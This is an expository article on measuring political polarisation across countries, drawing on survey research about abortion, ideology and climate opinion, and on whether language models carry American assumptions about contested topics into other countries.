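# How political disagreement differs between countries, and whether language models apply American divisions elsewhere

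## What it means for a question to be contested or settled in a country

Countries differ in which political and moral questions divide their people. In 2025 the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviours, including having an abortion, was morally unacceptable ("morally wrong" in the American version), morally acceptable or not a moral issue. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage et al., 2026) reports that 47% of Americans called having an abortion wrong, compared with 5% of Swedes and 93% of Indonesians. The question splits Americans almost evenly, while Swedes largely agree that abortion is not wrong and Indonesians largely agree that it is.

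Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer political questions for people in many countries. They learn largely from English text, and the published tests of their political neutrality mostly use American issues. A model might therefore tell a Swede that Sweden is divided over abortion, or overlook a dispute that Americans don't have. Opinion surveys provide a standard for judging whether a model describes a country correctly, though they cannot show whether models make these mistakes. That standard depends a good deal on what "contested" means.

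### Measures of division

The usual starting point is *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996), in which three Princeton sociologists tested a claim then common among American commentators, that the public was dividing into opposed cultural camps. Warren Rudman, a retired senator, had inferred this from the growing partisanship of Congress. The sociologists distrusted that inference because politicians can fight harder without any voter changing their mind, and people can be rude to each other over small differences. They defined polarisation by how far apart people's survey answers are.

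They proposed four dimensions of it, each based on an intuition about when disagreement leads to conflict. The article does not test these intuitions, although they could be tested.

Dispersion is how widely answers to a question vary within a country. It is measured by the variance (the average squared distance of the answers from their mean) or its square root, the standard deviation. DiMaggio and colleagues treated the variance as a guide to how much two people picked at random are likely to differ, and they expected a widely dispersed public to find centrist agreement harder to reach. A country's average does not show its dispersion. In *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) combined dozens of surveys into common scales. Israel and South Korea have nearly the same average on their scale of social liberalism, but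 the standard deviation is 0.78 in Israel and 0.30 in South Korea.

Opinion is bimodal when answers cluster in two camps with few people in between. This matters because people in the middle can often broker a compromise. The sociologists measured bimodality by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, minus 3. A bell curve scores 0, a sharp peak of agreement scores above 0, and two equal camps with nobody between them score −2. The camps can be close together, so a bimodal public can still have low dispersion.

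Ideological constraint is how far a person's position on one issue predicts their positions on others. The article measures it with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is near 0 when the answers to a set of questions are unrelated and near 1 when they rise and fall together. Constraint belongs on the list because dispersion and bimodality can be high without it. If everyone took an extreme position on every question but picked the extreme by tossing a coin, dispersion and bimodality would be as high as possible on each question. But people who agreed about abortion would be no more likely than anyone else to agree about taxes, so nobody could build a lasting political movement on more than one issue. DiMaggio and colleagues expected such a country to suffer gridlock rather than civil strife.

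Their remaining dimension, consolidation, is how closely opinions follow a socially important characteristic, such as religion, race or class. They would describe two groups as polarised in a way likely to cause conflict only if there was a substantial gap between the groups and little disagreement within each one. When a group's members disagree with each other, its leaders can't claim to speak for a shared position.

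Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan (2024), in *Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries*, point out that partisan polarisation is consolidation by party, or how strongly people's answers to a question depend on the party they support. They measure it for climate opinion in 36 countries using R², the share of the variance in answers that party support accounts for. This is the proportion by which the total squared error falls when you guess each person's answer from their party's average instead of the national average. R² rises when the parties move apart and also when each party becomes more united, so it covers both conditions for consolidation. It works with any number of parties and doesn't require placing them on a left-right line. Because extra parties push R² up mechanically, the paper uses a version that adjusts for their number.

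The gap between parties can widen while the overall balance of opinion ends up where it started, as has happened with abortion in the United States. In January 2026, 60% of American adults said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 38% said it should be illegal (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026, in *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal in All or Most Cases*). The figures were the same in 1995, though support was sometimes higher and sometimes lower in between. From 2007 to 2026, support for legal abortion rose from 63% to 84% among Democrats and fell from 39% to 36% among Republicans, counting independents who lean towards either party, so the gap doubled from 24 points to 48. If the two parties are treated as equal in size, these percentages imply that party accounted for about 6% of the variance in opinion in 2007 and about 24% in 2026.

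Earlier studies of the United States had described this pattern. DiMaggio and colleagues found little polarisation in two decades of American surveys, except on abortion and between Republicans and Democrats. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, concluded that Americans' attitudes had become no more variable, but that the electorate's partisanship seemed to have changed.

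Affective polarisation is dislike between supporters of rival parties, however much or little they disagree on issues, and none of these measures covers it. It tends to accompany disagreement on issues, but not everywhere. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports marked ideological differences without great animosity in the Netherlands, and severe animosity between largely moderate parties in Montenegro and Serbia. It also finds that 650 of the 1,309 papers on political polarisation that refer to a particular country mention the United States. Methods developed for two American parties do not always work elsewhere. In Finland or Sweden, a voter may feel warmly towards several parties at once, which makes it hard to define a single score for "us against them".

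Salience is how much attention an issue gets in a country's politics, whether or not people disagree on it. Attention to abortion in the United States rose sharply in 2022, when the Supreme Court's Dobbs decision ended the constitutional right to it. Yet support for legal abortion barely changed, from 61% a few months before the ruling to 63% in 2024 and 60% in 2026, according to Hartig and colleagues. News coverage can therefore mislead people about how divided a country is, because it follows salience much more closely than it follows the dispersion of opinion.

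### Three invented countries

The numbers in this example are invented. Countries A, B and C each have 100 people, who rate their agreement with a proposal on a five-point scale. Each country has two parties, X and Y, with 50 supporters each.

In both A and B, 50 people answer 2 and 50 answer 4, so the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, half the maximum possible on a five-point scale. A and B differ only in who gives which answer. In A, 45 of party X's 50 supporters answer 4, compared with only 5 of party Y's 50. In B, each party splits 25 to 25. In C, 95 people answer 4, and the other 5, all supporters of party Y, answer 2.

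In A, supporters of X average 3.8 and supporters of Y average 2.2, so each party's average is 0.8 from the national mean. The variance between parties is 0.8 squared, or 0.64, and the total variance is 1, so party accounts for 64% of it. In B, both parties average exactly 3, and knowing someone's party doesn't help you guess their answer.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
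| Answers | 50 at 2, 50 at 4 | 50 at 2, 50 at 4 | 5 at 2, 95 at 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Kurtosis | −2 | −2 | about +15 |
| Chance that two random people disagree | 51% | 51% | 10% |
| Average answer, party X and party Y | 3.8 and 2.2 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 3.8 |
| Variance that party accounts for | 64% | 0% | about 5% |

The question is contested in A and B and settled in C if we measure dispersion or bimodality. It is contested only in A if we measure partisan polarisation. Ibrahim and colleagues found similar differences among real countries, which rank quite differently on spread, bimodality and the alignment of positions across issues.

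B is the awkward case. Half the country disagrees with the other half, but no party gains by raising the matter, and there may be little political writing about it for a journalist or a language model to learn from. Opinion in B may still divide along social lines other than party. Pew Research Center's *Support for legal abortion is widespread in many places, especially in Europe* (2024) reports that 51% of adults in Israel favour legal abortion and 42% oppose it, but that support is 89% among secular Jews and 12% among the ultra-Orthodox and religious. A researcher who looked only at parties could miss a division of that kind.

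R² has a weakness too. It measures party's share of whatever disagreement exists, so it can be high when there is hardly any. If the five dissenters in C left party Y to found a small party, and the other 95 people all joined X, party would account for 100% of the variance, although 95 people in 100 would still agree. A milder case appears in Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026), where 29% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans say that being extremely rich is morally wrong. The gap is 22 points, but large majorities of both parties say it is not wrong.

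The table leaves out constraint, affective polarisation and salience because asking 100 people one question is not enough to measure them. Measuring constraint requires the same people's answers to at least one more question. Measuring affective polarisation requires data on how they feel about the other party, so the table does not show whether the supporters of X and Y in country A get on.

Real countries are seldom as clear-cut as A or C, and there is no agreed line between contested and settled questions. Caldwell and colleagues remark that researchers agree more readily on whether a political system is polarising than on what level of polarisation counts as high. A question that splits people 95 to 5 is clearly settled and one that splits them 50 to 50 is not, but a 70 to 30 split could be called either. The figures also depend on how the question is worded. Nearly half of Americans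 call abortion morally wrong, while 38% would make it illegal in all or most cases, so some people must object to it and still want it to be legal. An even split may be partly due to the survey's design, since DiMaggio and colleagues warn that survey designers often try to write questions that divide their respondents. Anyone who says abortion is "contested in the United States" therefore needs to specify the question and the measure.

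### Settled by evidence, by agreement or by law

"Settled" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the evidence leaves little room for doubt, that the public largely agrees, or that the matter is decided by law. From here on, "settled" by itself means that the public largely agrees.

The public can be divided on a question that scientists agree on, as it is on climate change. Caldwell and colleagues start from the scientific agreement that human activity is causing climate change, and show that in many countries supporters of different parties have grown further apart on how dangerous it is. The evidence is the same everywhere, but countries differ in how many people accept it and which parties those people vote for.

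Whether a particular vaccine is safe is a factual question that clinical trials and the monitoring of side effects can answer. Whether the state should make vaccination compulsory is a policy question that draws on the same facts but also requires a judgement about how much a government may demand of one person to protect others. Two people who accept every finding about safety can still disagree about that. Suppose a survey finds that half the adults in a country doubt that a well-tested vaccine is safe. Their doubt may have serious consequences for public health, but it does not change the trial results. A chatbot answering a user there accurately would report that opinion is divided even though the evidence consistently supports the vaccine's safety. It would be wrong to present the vaccine's safety as an open question out of respect for local opinion.

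The benefit of a vaccine can vary between countries because it depends on how common the disease is. In that case the evidence differs, and a model should go by the evidence for each country, whatever people there think of it. A model could also make the mistake of treating a factual claim as settled because almost everyone in a country agrees on it, when the claim is false or nobody has properly investigated it.

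The law on a question can also differ from public opinion. Since Dobbs, each American state has set its own rules on abortion. As of March 2026, Hartig and colleagues list 13 states that ban nearly all abortions, eight that set a limit at 20 weeks of pregnancy or earlier, and 29 where abortion remains at least as available as before the ruling. Texas and California now have opposing laws, although national opinion has hardly changed. Polish law permitted abortion to preserve a woman's health but, unlike the law in most of the places Pew Research Center surveyed, did not generally allow it up to a set point in pregnancy. Yet Pew reported in 2024 that 56% of Poles said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, while 36% said it should be illegal. Laws are generally stricter where support for legal abortion is lower, but the exceptions are large enough that a country's laws are not a reliable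 guide to its public opinion.

### A model's contested-topic map

A language model could acquire American assumptions about which topics are controversial at either of two stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict very large amounts of text. Nobody tells it which subjects are controversial, but it can learn this from how the text discusses them. If most of the text about abortion describes a bitter national argument, the model will tend to describe one too. In post-training, developers shape how the model responds to users by training it further on example answers, people's ratings of its answers, or written rules. A rule such as "give both sides on controversial political topics" requires someone or something to decide which topics are controversial.

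A model's contested-topic map is the pattern of which questions it treats as contested and which as settled. The model may not store this map as a list, so researchers have to infer it from several kinds of behaviour.

A model may explicitly label a topic controversial, set out two sides, decline to answer, decline to give its own opinion, or take a stance. If asked, it may also predict how opinion is divided, such as the share of Swedes who think abortion should be legal.

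These behaviours can conflict, and some are better evidence than others. A model could correctly predict that about 95% of Swedes favour legal abortion, then tell a Swedish user that the subject is deeply divisive. Failing to use information it has calls for a different remedy from not having it. Declining is especially hard to interpret, because a developer may have ruled out a whole subject for reasons unrelated to public disagreement, such as legal risk or the danger of giving bad medical advice. Taking a stance is also ambiguous, because people often take stances on contested questions. A model's predictions of opinion can be checked directly against a survey, but accurate predictions about a country don't show how the model treats a user from there.

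An account of which questions are contested in a country can be wrong in two ways. The first, false controversy, is treating a settled question as contested. If a chatbot tells a user in Stockholm that Swedes are sharply split over whether abortion should be legal, that is false controversy as measured by dispersion, because Pew Research Center found 95% of Swedes on one side. The chatbot could accurately mention that a minority disagrees, but it would be wrong to present a 95–5 split as close to even.

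Missed controversy is the error of treating a question as settled for a country where it is contested. Models may be likely to make this error about contraception. Only 8% of Americans call using contraceptives morally wrong, so the question is settled in the United States. But 48% of people in India and 47% in Nigeria call it morally unacceptable, according to Evans and colleagues. A model that answered an Indian user as if nobody could object would be applying an American consensus to India, which is the opposite of the error in the Swedish case.

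Whether a model has made an error can depend on how controversy is measured. Suppose a model treats the question in country B as settled. It has missed a controversy if the measure is dispersion, because half the population disagrees with the other half, but not if the measure is partisan polarisation, because the question does not divide people by party.

A neutrality test built on American issues and scored against American opinion therefore cannot detect either error in other countries. A model that applies American divisions everywhere would score the same on it as one that correctly distinguishes contested from settled questions in each country. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to ask the same question on behalf of users in at least two countries where public opinion differs, and compare each answer with a survey from that country.

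## What different countries are divided about: surveys across many issues

A list of American issues may leave out whatever divides another country. Ibrahim and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out whether countries argue about the same subjects, placing 1.14 million people from 141 countries on common scales of political opinion. Their study appeared in September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. It covers only people, but a companion paper adds 65 language models to the same scales.

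### Putting different questionnaires on one scale

Surveys rarely ask the same things everywhere. The Afrobarometer, which polls African countries, asks at length about corruption and trust in institutions but has no question on economic left and right. The European Social Survey asks repeatedly about redistribution but covers only a small part of the world. A Ghanaian and a Dane may have answered none of the same questions, so researchers cannot compare their views directly.

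The researchers pooled 1,299 survey questions from nine cross-national programmes and 23 national election studies. They decided by hand which questions from different surveys measured the same thing and in which direction to score each one. "Immigrants take jobs away" and "immigrants are good for the economy" both measure attitudes to immigration, but agreeing with one is like disagreeing with the other. A question scored in the wrong direction is hard to spot because the resulting numbers still look plausible. Correcting the direction of 277 questions changed the estimates more than any choice about the statistical model did.

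They then fitted a graded response model, which comes from the measurement of ability in tests. It assumes that each person has a position θ on a hidden scale. The chance that they choose answer k or a higher one is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here b_k is the position at which that chance reaches 50%, and a, the question's discrimination, is how sharply the chance rises around that point. For a hypothetical question with a threshold of 0.5, a person at 1.5 gives the higher answer 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5. An answer is therefore much better evidence of where someone stands when a is 2. The model uses the same a and b for each question in every country, so the 134 questions that appear in more than one programme put all the questions on a common scale. On that scale, 0 is the world's median respondent and 1 unit is one standard deviation across people.

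Two of the four scales, social liberalism and economic left-right, mean roughly what their names suggest. Democratic commitment combines attitudes to authoritarian rule with satisfaction with how democracy is working, and anti-elite sentiment combines perceptions of corruption with distrust of institutions. These combinations make some results harder to interpret. People in a country divided over "democratic commitment" may disagree more about the government's performance than about whether to hold elections.

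### Disagreement within countries

Most of the world's political disagreement is between people who live in the same country. Differences between countries account for 12% of the variance in economic left-right views, 24% in social liberalism, 25% in anti-elite sentiment and 42% in commitment to democracy; differences within countries account for the rest.

Israel and South Korea have nearly equal averages on social liberalism (+0.08 and +0.10), but opinion varies much more within Israel, where the standard deviation is 0.78, compared with 0.30 in South Korea. If opinion in both countries followed a bell curve, about 52% of Israelis would be more than half a unit from their national average, compared with about 10% of South Koreans. A model that learned only the two averages would have no basis for describing the countries differently.

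The surveys themselves could produce a gap like this, because short questionnaires and overlapping surveys both inflate the apparent spread. The researchers therefore chose two countries that were covered by the same number of survey programmes and whose respondents had answered similar numbers of questions. They then corrected both figures for the remaining error.

Demographic differences explain little of the disagreement within countries. In the typical country, age makes the largest difference, with people over 65 being 0.29 units more socially conservative than people under 30. This gap is small compared with the uncorrected spread within a country, which is around 0.8. In some countries, older people are more liberal than younger people.

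### What each region divides over

The researchers ranked countries by their spread of opinion on each scale, then took the scale on which a country ranked highest as the subject it was most divided about. They could do this for 81 countries.

| Region | Most common main division | Share of the region's countries |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | Social liberalism | 38% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | Democratic commitment | 67% |
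| Middle East and North Africa | Democratic commitment | 50% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Economic left-right | 62% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Anti-elite sentiment | 3 of 5 countries |

Ibrahim and colleagues emphasise that 39 of the 81 countries (48%) are most divided over democratic commitment or anti-elite sentiment, which a left-right scale would miss. But because the method ranks countries separately on each of four scales, about a quarter of them would be most divided on each scale by chance, and about half on these two. The regional pattern is better evidence than this total, since chance would rarely put so many Latin American countries on one scale and so many East Asian countries on another. The African row is weak because the Afrobarometer lacks economic questions, which excludes most of the continent.

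Iraq, the main example, is at the 14th percentile of the world's countries for division on social issues and the 15th on economic ones, so its public would look fairly united in a left-right survey. But it is at the 79th percentile for division on democratic commitment and the 93rd on anti-elite sentiment. A neutrality test with questions only about abortion, immigration and taxes would miss the subjects on which Iraqis are unusually divided.

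These four percentiles are not equally reliable, because a question may not measure the same attitude everywhere. To check, the researchers refitted each scale in five regions and compared the questions' discriminations. If the same questions were informative in every region, the correlation between regions would be close to 1. The median correlation was 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment, 0.57 for economic left-right and 0.28 for social liberalism. In the Middle East and North Africa, the discriminations on social liberalism had almost no relationship to the worldwide ones. So there is good evidence that Iraqis are divided about their elites, but much weaker evidence that they are united on social issues.

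The democratic commitment scale could not be checked in this way, because too few of its questions were asked in all five regions. The results for East Asia and the Arab countries depend heavily on that scale.

All these rankings are based on broad scales, so they don't show which specific questions divide a country. A country with a low spread on social liberalism could still be evenly split on one question within that scale.

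### How unusual American ideology is

Americans who are conservative on social questions tend to be right-wing on economic ones too, a pattern called ideological constraint. Ibrahim and colleagues put the correlation between Americans' positions on the social and economic scales at +0.70, which means that social positions account for about half the variance in economic positions.

The median correlation between social conservatism and right-wing economic views is −0.015 across the 83 countries where it could be calculated, so in the typical country the two are almost unrelated. The correlation exceeds +0.1 in only 19 countries. Canada has the second-highest correlation, at +0.46, and Germany the third-highest, at +0.44. In Austria it is −0.47, so socially conservative Austrians tend to be on the economic left.

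Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) reached a similar conclusion earlier, by a simpler method, in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* They used World Values Survey data collected from 99 nations between 1989 and 2014, and paired three cultural attitudes (on sexual morality, immigration and women's place in the workforce) with two economic ones (on welfare and on private or state ownership of business). Depending on the pair, people who were right-wing on one attitude were significantly more likely to be right-wing on the other in 7% to 21% of nations, and significantly more likely to be left-wing on the other in 34% to 58%. The average correlations were small, though, so cultural and economic attitudes can fairly be called unrelated in many countries.

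Malka and colleagues suggest that people who value security, or who have less money and education, often want the protection of both traditional norms and a generous welfare state. That would make them culturally right-wing and economically left-wing. Parties and the media can counteract this tendency by presenting conservative social views and free-market economics as a package, but only for people who follow politics. Consistent with this explanation, the positive link between cultural and economic conservatism appeared mainly among politically engaged people in developed, less traditional countries.

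The larger study also finds more constraint among people interested in politics, but only in countries that have any. Constraint was barely correlated with how far apart a country's parties are (+0.09 across 80 countries). With so few countries, the study could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a strong one. Why the United States stands out so much remains unexplained.

The +0.70 figure needs some caution because it probably depends on which American surveys are included. When the researchers divided Americans into three groups by political interest, the correlations were +0.15, +0.30 and +0.54, all too low to average +0.70. A likely reason for the mismatch is that not every survey asks about political interest, so the three groups may come from only part of the American sample.

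Weak measurement could also push other countries' results towards zero, since in many of them the economic scale depends on a single question about redistribution. Correcting for average measurement error moves the median only to −0.021, but an average correction can't fix a scale that works badly in a particular country. The 99-nation study did not use these scales, so its agreement with these results makes weak measurement a less likely explanation.

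Americans' views have not always been so consistent across issues. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, found that in 1988 Americans with generally right-leaning views did not necessarily hold more restrictive views on abortion than left-leaning Americans. They do now. A language model trained mainly on recent American text could learn which views go together in the United States and apply the same pattern to people elsewhere. It might predict, for instance, that an Austrian who opposes immigration also wants a smaller welfare state. None of these studies tests whether models do that.

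### Why measures of polarisation disagree

Ibrahim and colleagues also ranked countries by three measures of polarisation: spread, bimodality and alignment, their name for the correlation between social and economic positions. The rank correlation between two measures is +1 if they put countries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For social liberalism, the rank correlation was −0.15 between spread and bimodality, −0.08 between bimodality and alignment, and +0.28 between spread and alignment.

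Two camps can hold views that are close together, and opinion can be widely spread on each issue without being consistent across issues. For example, the United States and Austria both rank among the six most widely spread publics on social liberalism, but they are at opposite ends of the ranking for alignment.

Austria ranks last on alignment because its alignment is negative. Social views predict economic views about as well there as in Canada, but in the opposite direction. A ranking that ignored the plus or minus sign might agree more closely with the ranking by spread.

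The evidence on bimodality is weaker still. People who answer only a few multiple-choice questions can end up at only a few positions on a scale, and the gaps between those positions can look like gaps between camps. When the researchers tried the standard remedy, the new bimodality scores had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.08). They concluded that they could not rank countries on bimodality with their data. A measure with that much error would correlate poorly with anything, so its low correlations with spread and alignment don't show that bimodality is truly independent of them. The evidence that spread and alignment are different things is much stronger.

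### When surveys of the same country disagree

Two surveys can place the same country quite differently. On social liberalism, a recent round of the European Social Survey placed national populations 0.61 units from where the World Values Survey did, in the same direction in all eight countries they shared. That gap is larger than the difference between old and young people in most countries. It probably comes from the choice of questions rather than a real change in opinion, because successive rounds of a programme that repeats its questions usually differ by only 0.05 to 0.11 units.

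Pooling surveys makes differences between surveys of the same country look like division among its citizens. Iceland would have appeared to be the most divided country in the world, largely because its national election study and its European Social Survey sample were 0.78 units apart. When Ibrahim and colleagues removed the differences between surveys within each country, Denmark fell from 5th to 28th in the ranking by spread, and Czechia from 4th to 29th. North Macedonia ranked first, but only one survey programme covers it, so there were no such differences to remove. Exact places in this ranking are a poor basis for choosing countries for a test of language models.

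The data are also a snapshot, so they can't show whether a country has become more or less divided. The surveys date from 2013 to 2025, mostly from 2021 onwards.

### Change since 1999

Young and colleagues can say more about change, because they used 14 questions that the World Values Survey and the European Values Survey have repeated since 1999. They used k-means clustering to split each country's respondents into two groups, so that people in each group gave answers as similar as possible. They measured how far apart the groups' average answers were, how much people disagreed within each group, and how equal the groups were in size. They consider a country most polarised when its two groups are far apart and equal in size, and the members of each group agree with one another. The method always produces two groups, even when opinions cluster around a single point, so the groups themselves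 are not evidence that a country is divided into two camps.

In 76 countries with at least two surveys, the distance between the groups grew by 0.0008 a year on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement within the groups also grew, by 0.0005 a year, and the groups' relative size showed no clear trend. The researchers count disagreement within groups as reducing polarisation, so they found no clear evidence of a global rise in polarisation.

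That conclusion depends on how polarisation is defined, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no principled way to weigh one change against the other. If polarisation means dispersion, it has probably risen slightly, because wider gaps between groups and wider disagreement within them both spread people's answers out. Falkenberg and colleagues also report no global increase in ideological polarisation among the public, but they cite an earlier version of this study, so their statement adds no independent support.

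The American trend is much steeper. Using a different set of 14 questions, Young and colleagues found that the distance between the two American groups rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, with almost all of the increase between 2008 and 2020. The average rate of increase over the whole period was about five times the global rate, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed. Disagreement within the American groups stayed about the same. Someone who generalised from the United States would expect a worldwide surge in polarisation, which the global surveys do not show.

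The researchers also looked for possible causes in a smaller set of 57 countries, surveyed between 1999 and 2018. None of the 14 factors they tested, which included internet use, press freedom and unemployment, was associated with higher polarisation on all three measures. Ethnically diverse countries had groups that were further apart, but also less united and less equal in size. These are correlations, and the study had too few surveys per country to test for causation.

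Across all 105 countries, cultural questions such as the acceptability of abortion and homosexuality separated the two groups most. In the United States, economic questions such as health insurance were also among the most divisive. These results are compatible with the finding that many countries are most divided over democracy or elites, because the two studies measure division differently. Young and colleagues look for the questions that best separate two groups within a country, while Ibrahim and colleagues look for issues on which a country is more divided than other countries are. Iraqis, for example, could differ more over abortion than over anything else and still be less divided about it than people in most other countries.

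The choice of questions probably matters as well. Five of the 14 concern abortion, homosexuality, divorce, prostitution and euthanasia, and people who accept one of these often accept the others. A method for finding like-minded groups tends to divide people on the subject with the most related questions. None of the 14 is about corruption among politicians or trust in institutions, so the method was unlikely to find a division over elites.

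Countries with a low score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, typically have a large culturally conservative majority and a small liberal minority. As the score rises, the two groups become more equal in size and both become more liberal. In the most developed countries, the liberal group is usually larger. Cultural questions divide people almost everywhere, but the even split in the United States is a poor guide to the balance of opinion in less developed countries.

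## Climate: when party supporters grew apart in 36 countries

Climate change is the clearest example of how an issue can come to divide party supporters in some countries but not others. Most of the evidence on timing comes from Caldwell and colleagues, whose data run from 1993 to 2020. They studied voters and did not test language models, so their work addresses only the first half of the claim, that countries differ in whether and when an issue becomes partisan.

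### What four surveys can measure

The International Social Survey Programme puts the same questions to national samples in many countries. It asked about the environment in 1993, 2000, 2010 and 2020. Caldwell and colleagues used four of its questions. One was about how dangerous climate change is for the environment. The other three were about how willing people would be to pay much higher prices, pay much higher taxes or accept a lower standard of living to protect the environment.

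The three questions about costs don't mention climate. The researchers defend them as the best long-running substitute for questions about climate policy. They cite an experiment in which people supported costly policies about equally whether the policies were said to help the climate or the environment in some other way.

A separate regression for each question, country and year predicted people's answers from the party they supported. Its adjusted R² measures the share of the variance in answers that party accounts for. Each party has its own term in the regression, so the data determine which parties' supporters are more worried and by how much. People who name no party form a separate group.

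Earlier cross-national studies placed each party on a left-right scale and tested whether concern about climate change fell towards the right. This can miss a lot of disagreement in a country with many parties. Suppose supporters of the main centre-left and centre-right parties have the same views on climate, while green voters are much more worried and supporters of a populist party with left-wing economic policies are much less worried. A left-right scale would obscure that division, but separate terms for each party would capture it.

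Because the score counts people without a party, a country where most people support no party will score low even if its few partisans are far apart. A low score shows that party explains little of the country's disagreement, but it doesn't show that the parties' supporters agree.

Surveys this far apart can date a change to within a decade at best, and many countries missed some of them. If all 36 countries had taken part in all four surveys, there would have been 144 national samples, but the number of scores in the study implies about 100, or fewer than three per country. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line to each country's scores, using a model that pulls countries with little data towards the average trend. This line can show that party division grew between the 1990s and 2020, but not whether it grew steadily or jumped after a particular election, law or treaty.

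The wording of the question about danger also changed, from "greenhouse effect" in 1993 and 2000 to "climate change" in 2010 and 2020. Since it changed in every country, it is unlikely to explain why party supporters grew apart in only some of them.

### Where party supporters diverged, and over what

Party division over the danger of climate change clearly grew in 14 of the 36 countries, meaning that the model's estimated probability of an upward trend was above 95%. Five of the 14 are English-speaking (the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Britain), and the other nine are Switzerland, Germany, Denmark, Spain, Finland, France, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. Division rose most steeply in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, which also reached the highest levels. In the remaining 22 countries, including Hungary, Russia, Japan, Mexico and Israel, party explained little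 of people's climate concern at either the start or the end of the period.

Division over paying to protect the environment also grew in 14 countries, 11 of which were among the 14 where division over the danger of climate change grew. In Britain, France and Iceland, division clearly grew only over the danger, and in the Netherlands, Czechia and Slovakia, only over paying.

To judge whether these divisions were large, Caldwell and colleagues compared them with party division on two economic questions: whether private enterprise is the best way to solve the country's economic problems, and whether the government should reduce income differences. The table shows the comparison at the last survey in each country where division had clearly grown.

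| Party division compared with economic questions | Danger of climate change | Paying to protect the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Greater | United States, Australia, New Zealand | Switzerland, Finland, Netherlands, Germany, Slovakia |
| More than 75% as great | Britain, Canada, Norway, Finland, Switzerland, Germany | Czechia, Norway |
| More than 40% as great | Iceland, Denmark, Spain | Sweden, Canada, Spain, Denmark, New Zealand, Australia, United States |

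A country can reach the top row because its party supporters barely differ on economics, so Slovakia's position doesn't prove that Slovaks are sharply split over environmental costs. Comparing the columns is more informative. In the English-speaking countries, party supporters diverged faster and further over the danger of climate change than over paying for environmental protection. In Western Europe, they tended to end up more divided over paying than over the danger. A language model that applied American divisions to Finland would be right that Finnish parties' supporters disagree, but could be wrong about what they disagree on most.

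### Which parties the division runs between

Caldwell and colleagues next sorted people into three groups: supporters of green parties, supporters of right-wing populist parties, and everyone else. If these three groups explain nearly as much of the variance as the full list of parties does, then the greens and the populists account for most of the division.

Green and populist supporters accounted for nearly all the growth in division over the danger of climate change in Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Germany. In the United States and Britain, the three-group measure showed no significant growth, so the divergence must have been mainly between supporters of the mainstream parties. Green and populist supporters mattered more on the cost questions, including in Australia and New Zealand.

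When small parties drive a division between party supporters, the division can grow without anyone changing their mind about the climate. If a green party grows from 2% of voters to 15% by attracting people who were already worried, the party someone supports predicts more accurately whether they are worried. The researchers recognise that people may adopt their party's views or move to a party that shares theirs, and their data can't distinguish between the two.

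Overall public disagreement does not explain the trend. When the researchers controlled for the standard deviation of opinion in each country and year, the growth in party division barely changed. Many countries therefore moved somewhat from the invented country B, where opinion was split but not by party, towards country A.

Controlling for average opinion made little difference either. The researchers take this as evidence that supporters of different parties moved in different directions, rather than all becoming more concerned at different speeds.

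Another possible explanation is that people who favour free markets vote for right-wing parties and also dislike the state intervention that climate policy requires. If so, climate concern should have become tied to economic views about as fast as to party. That happened in the United States, and roughly in Canada and Spain, but in most countries the link with economic views grew more slowly. The United States and Canada are also where Ibrahim and colleagues found the strongest link between social and economic views.

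Other European evidence also suggests that climate opinion doesn't simply follow from economic views. Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* reports that 38% of voters for social democratic parties were very or extremely worried about climate change, compared with 26% of voters for conservative parties. Party differences remained after the researchers accounted for views on income redistribution, gender equality, gay rights and immigration.

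### The American divergence

American parties were once closer on the environment. Since the 1970s, the General Social Survey, a poll of American adults, has included a question on whether the country spends too little on environmental protection. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say it spent too little. Support for more spending then rose in both parties during the 1980s, faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade. It reopened in the 1990s and 2000s, when Republican support fell sharply while Democratic support stayed roughly level. Part of that fall may reflect a more general turn against government spending in the early 1990s.

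In 1997, when the polling company Gallup first asked whether global warming would seriously threaten people's way of life in their lifetime, Democrats and Republicans were about 15 points apart. By 2026, 68% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans expected such a threat, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026). The gap on causes grew by about as much. In 2001, majorities in both parties (72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans) attributed rising temperatures to pollution from human activities. In 2026, the figures were 90% and 28%.

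Caldwell and colleagues summarise earlier American research as finding that Republicans became more sceptical first, from the 1990s, and that Democrats became more concerned later. Gallup's data on worry fit the later part of that account. The share of Democrats who worried "a great deal" about warming averaged 49% between 2009 and 2016 and 69% from 2017 onwards. Among Republicans the average fell from 15% to 11%, and the share reached a new low of 6% in 2026.

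Much of the divergence between Republicans and Democrats over the causes of global warming had happened by 2016. In Pew Research Center surveys reported in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026), the share of Democrats who said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity rose from 66% in 2016 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share was 20% in 2016 and 21% in 2026. The gap grew from 46 points to 54.

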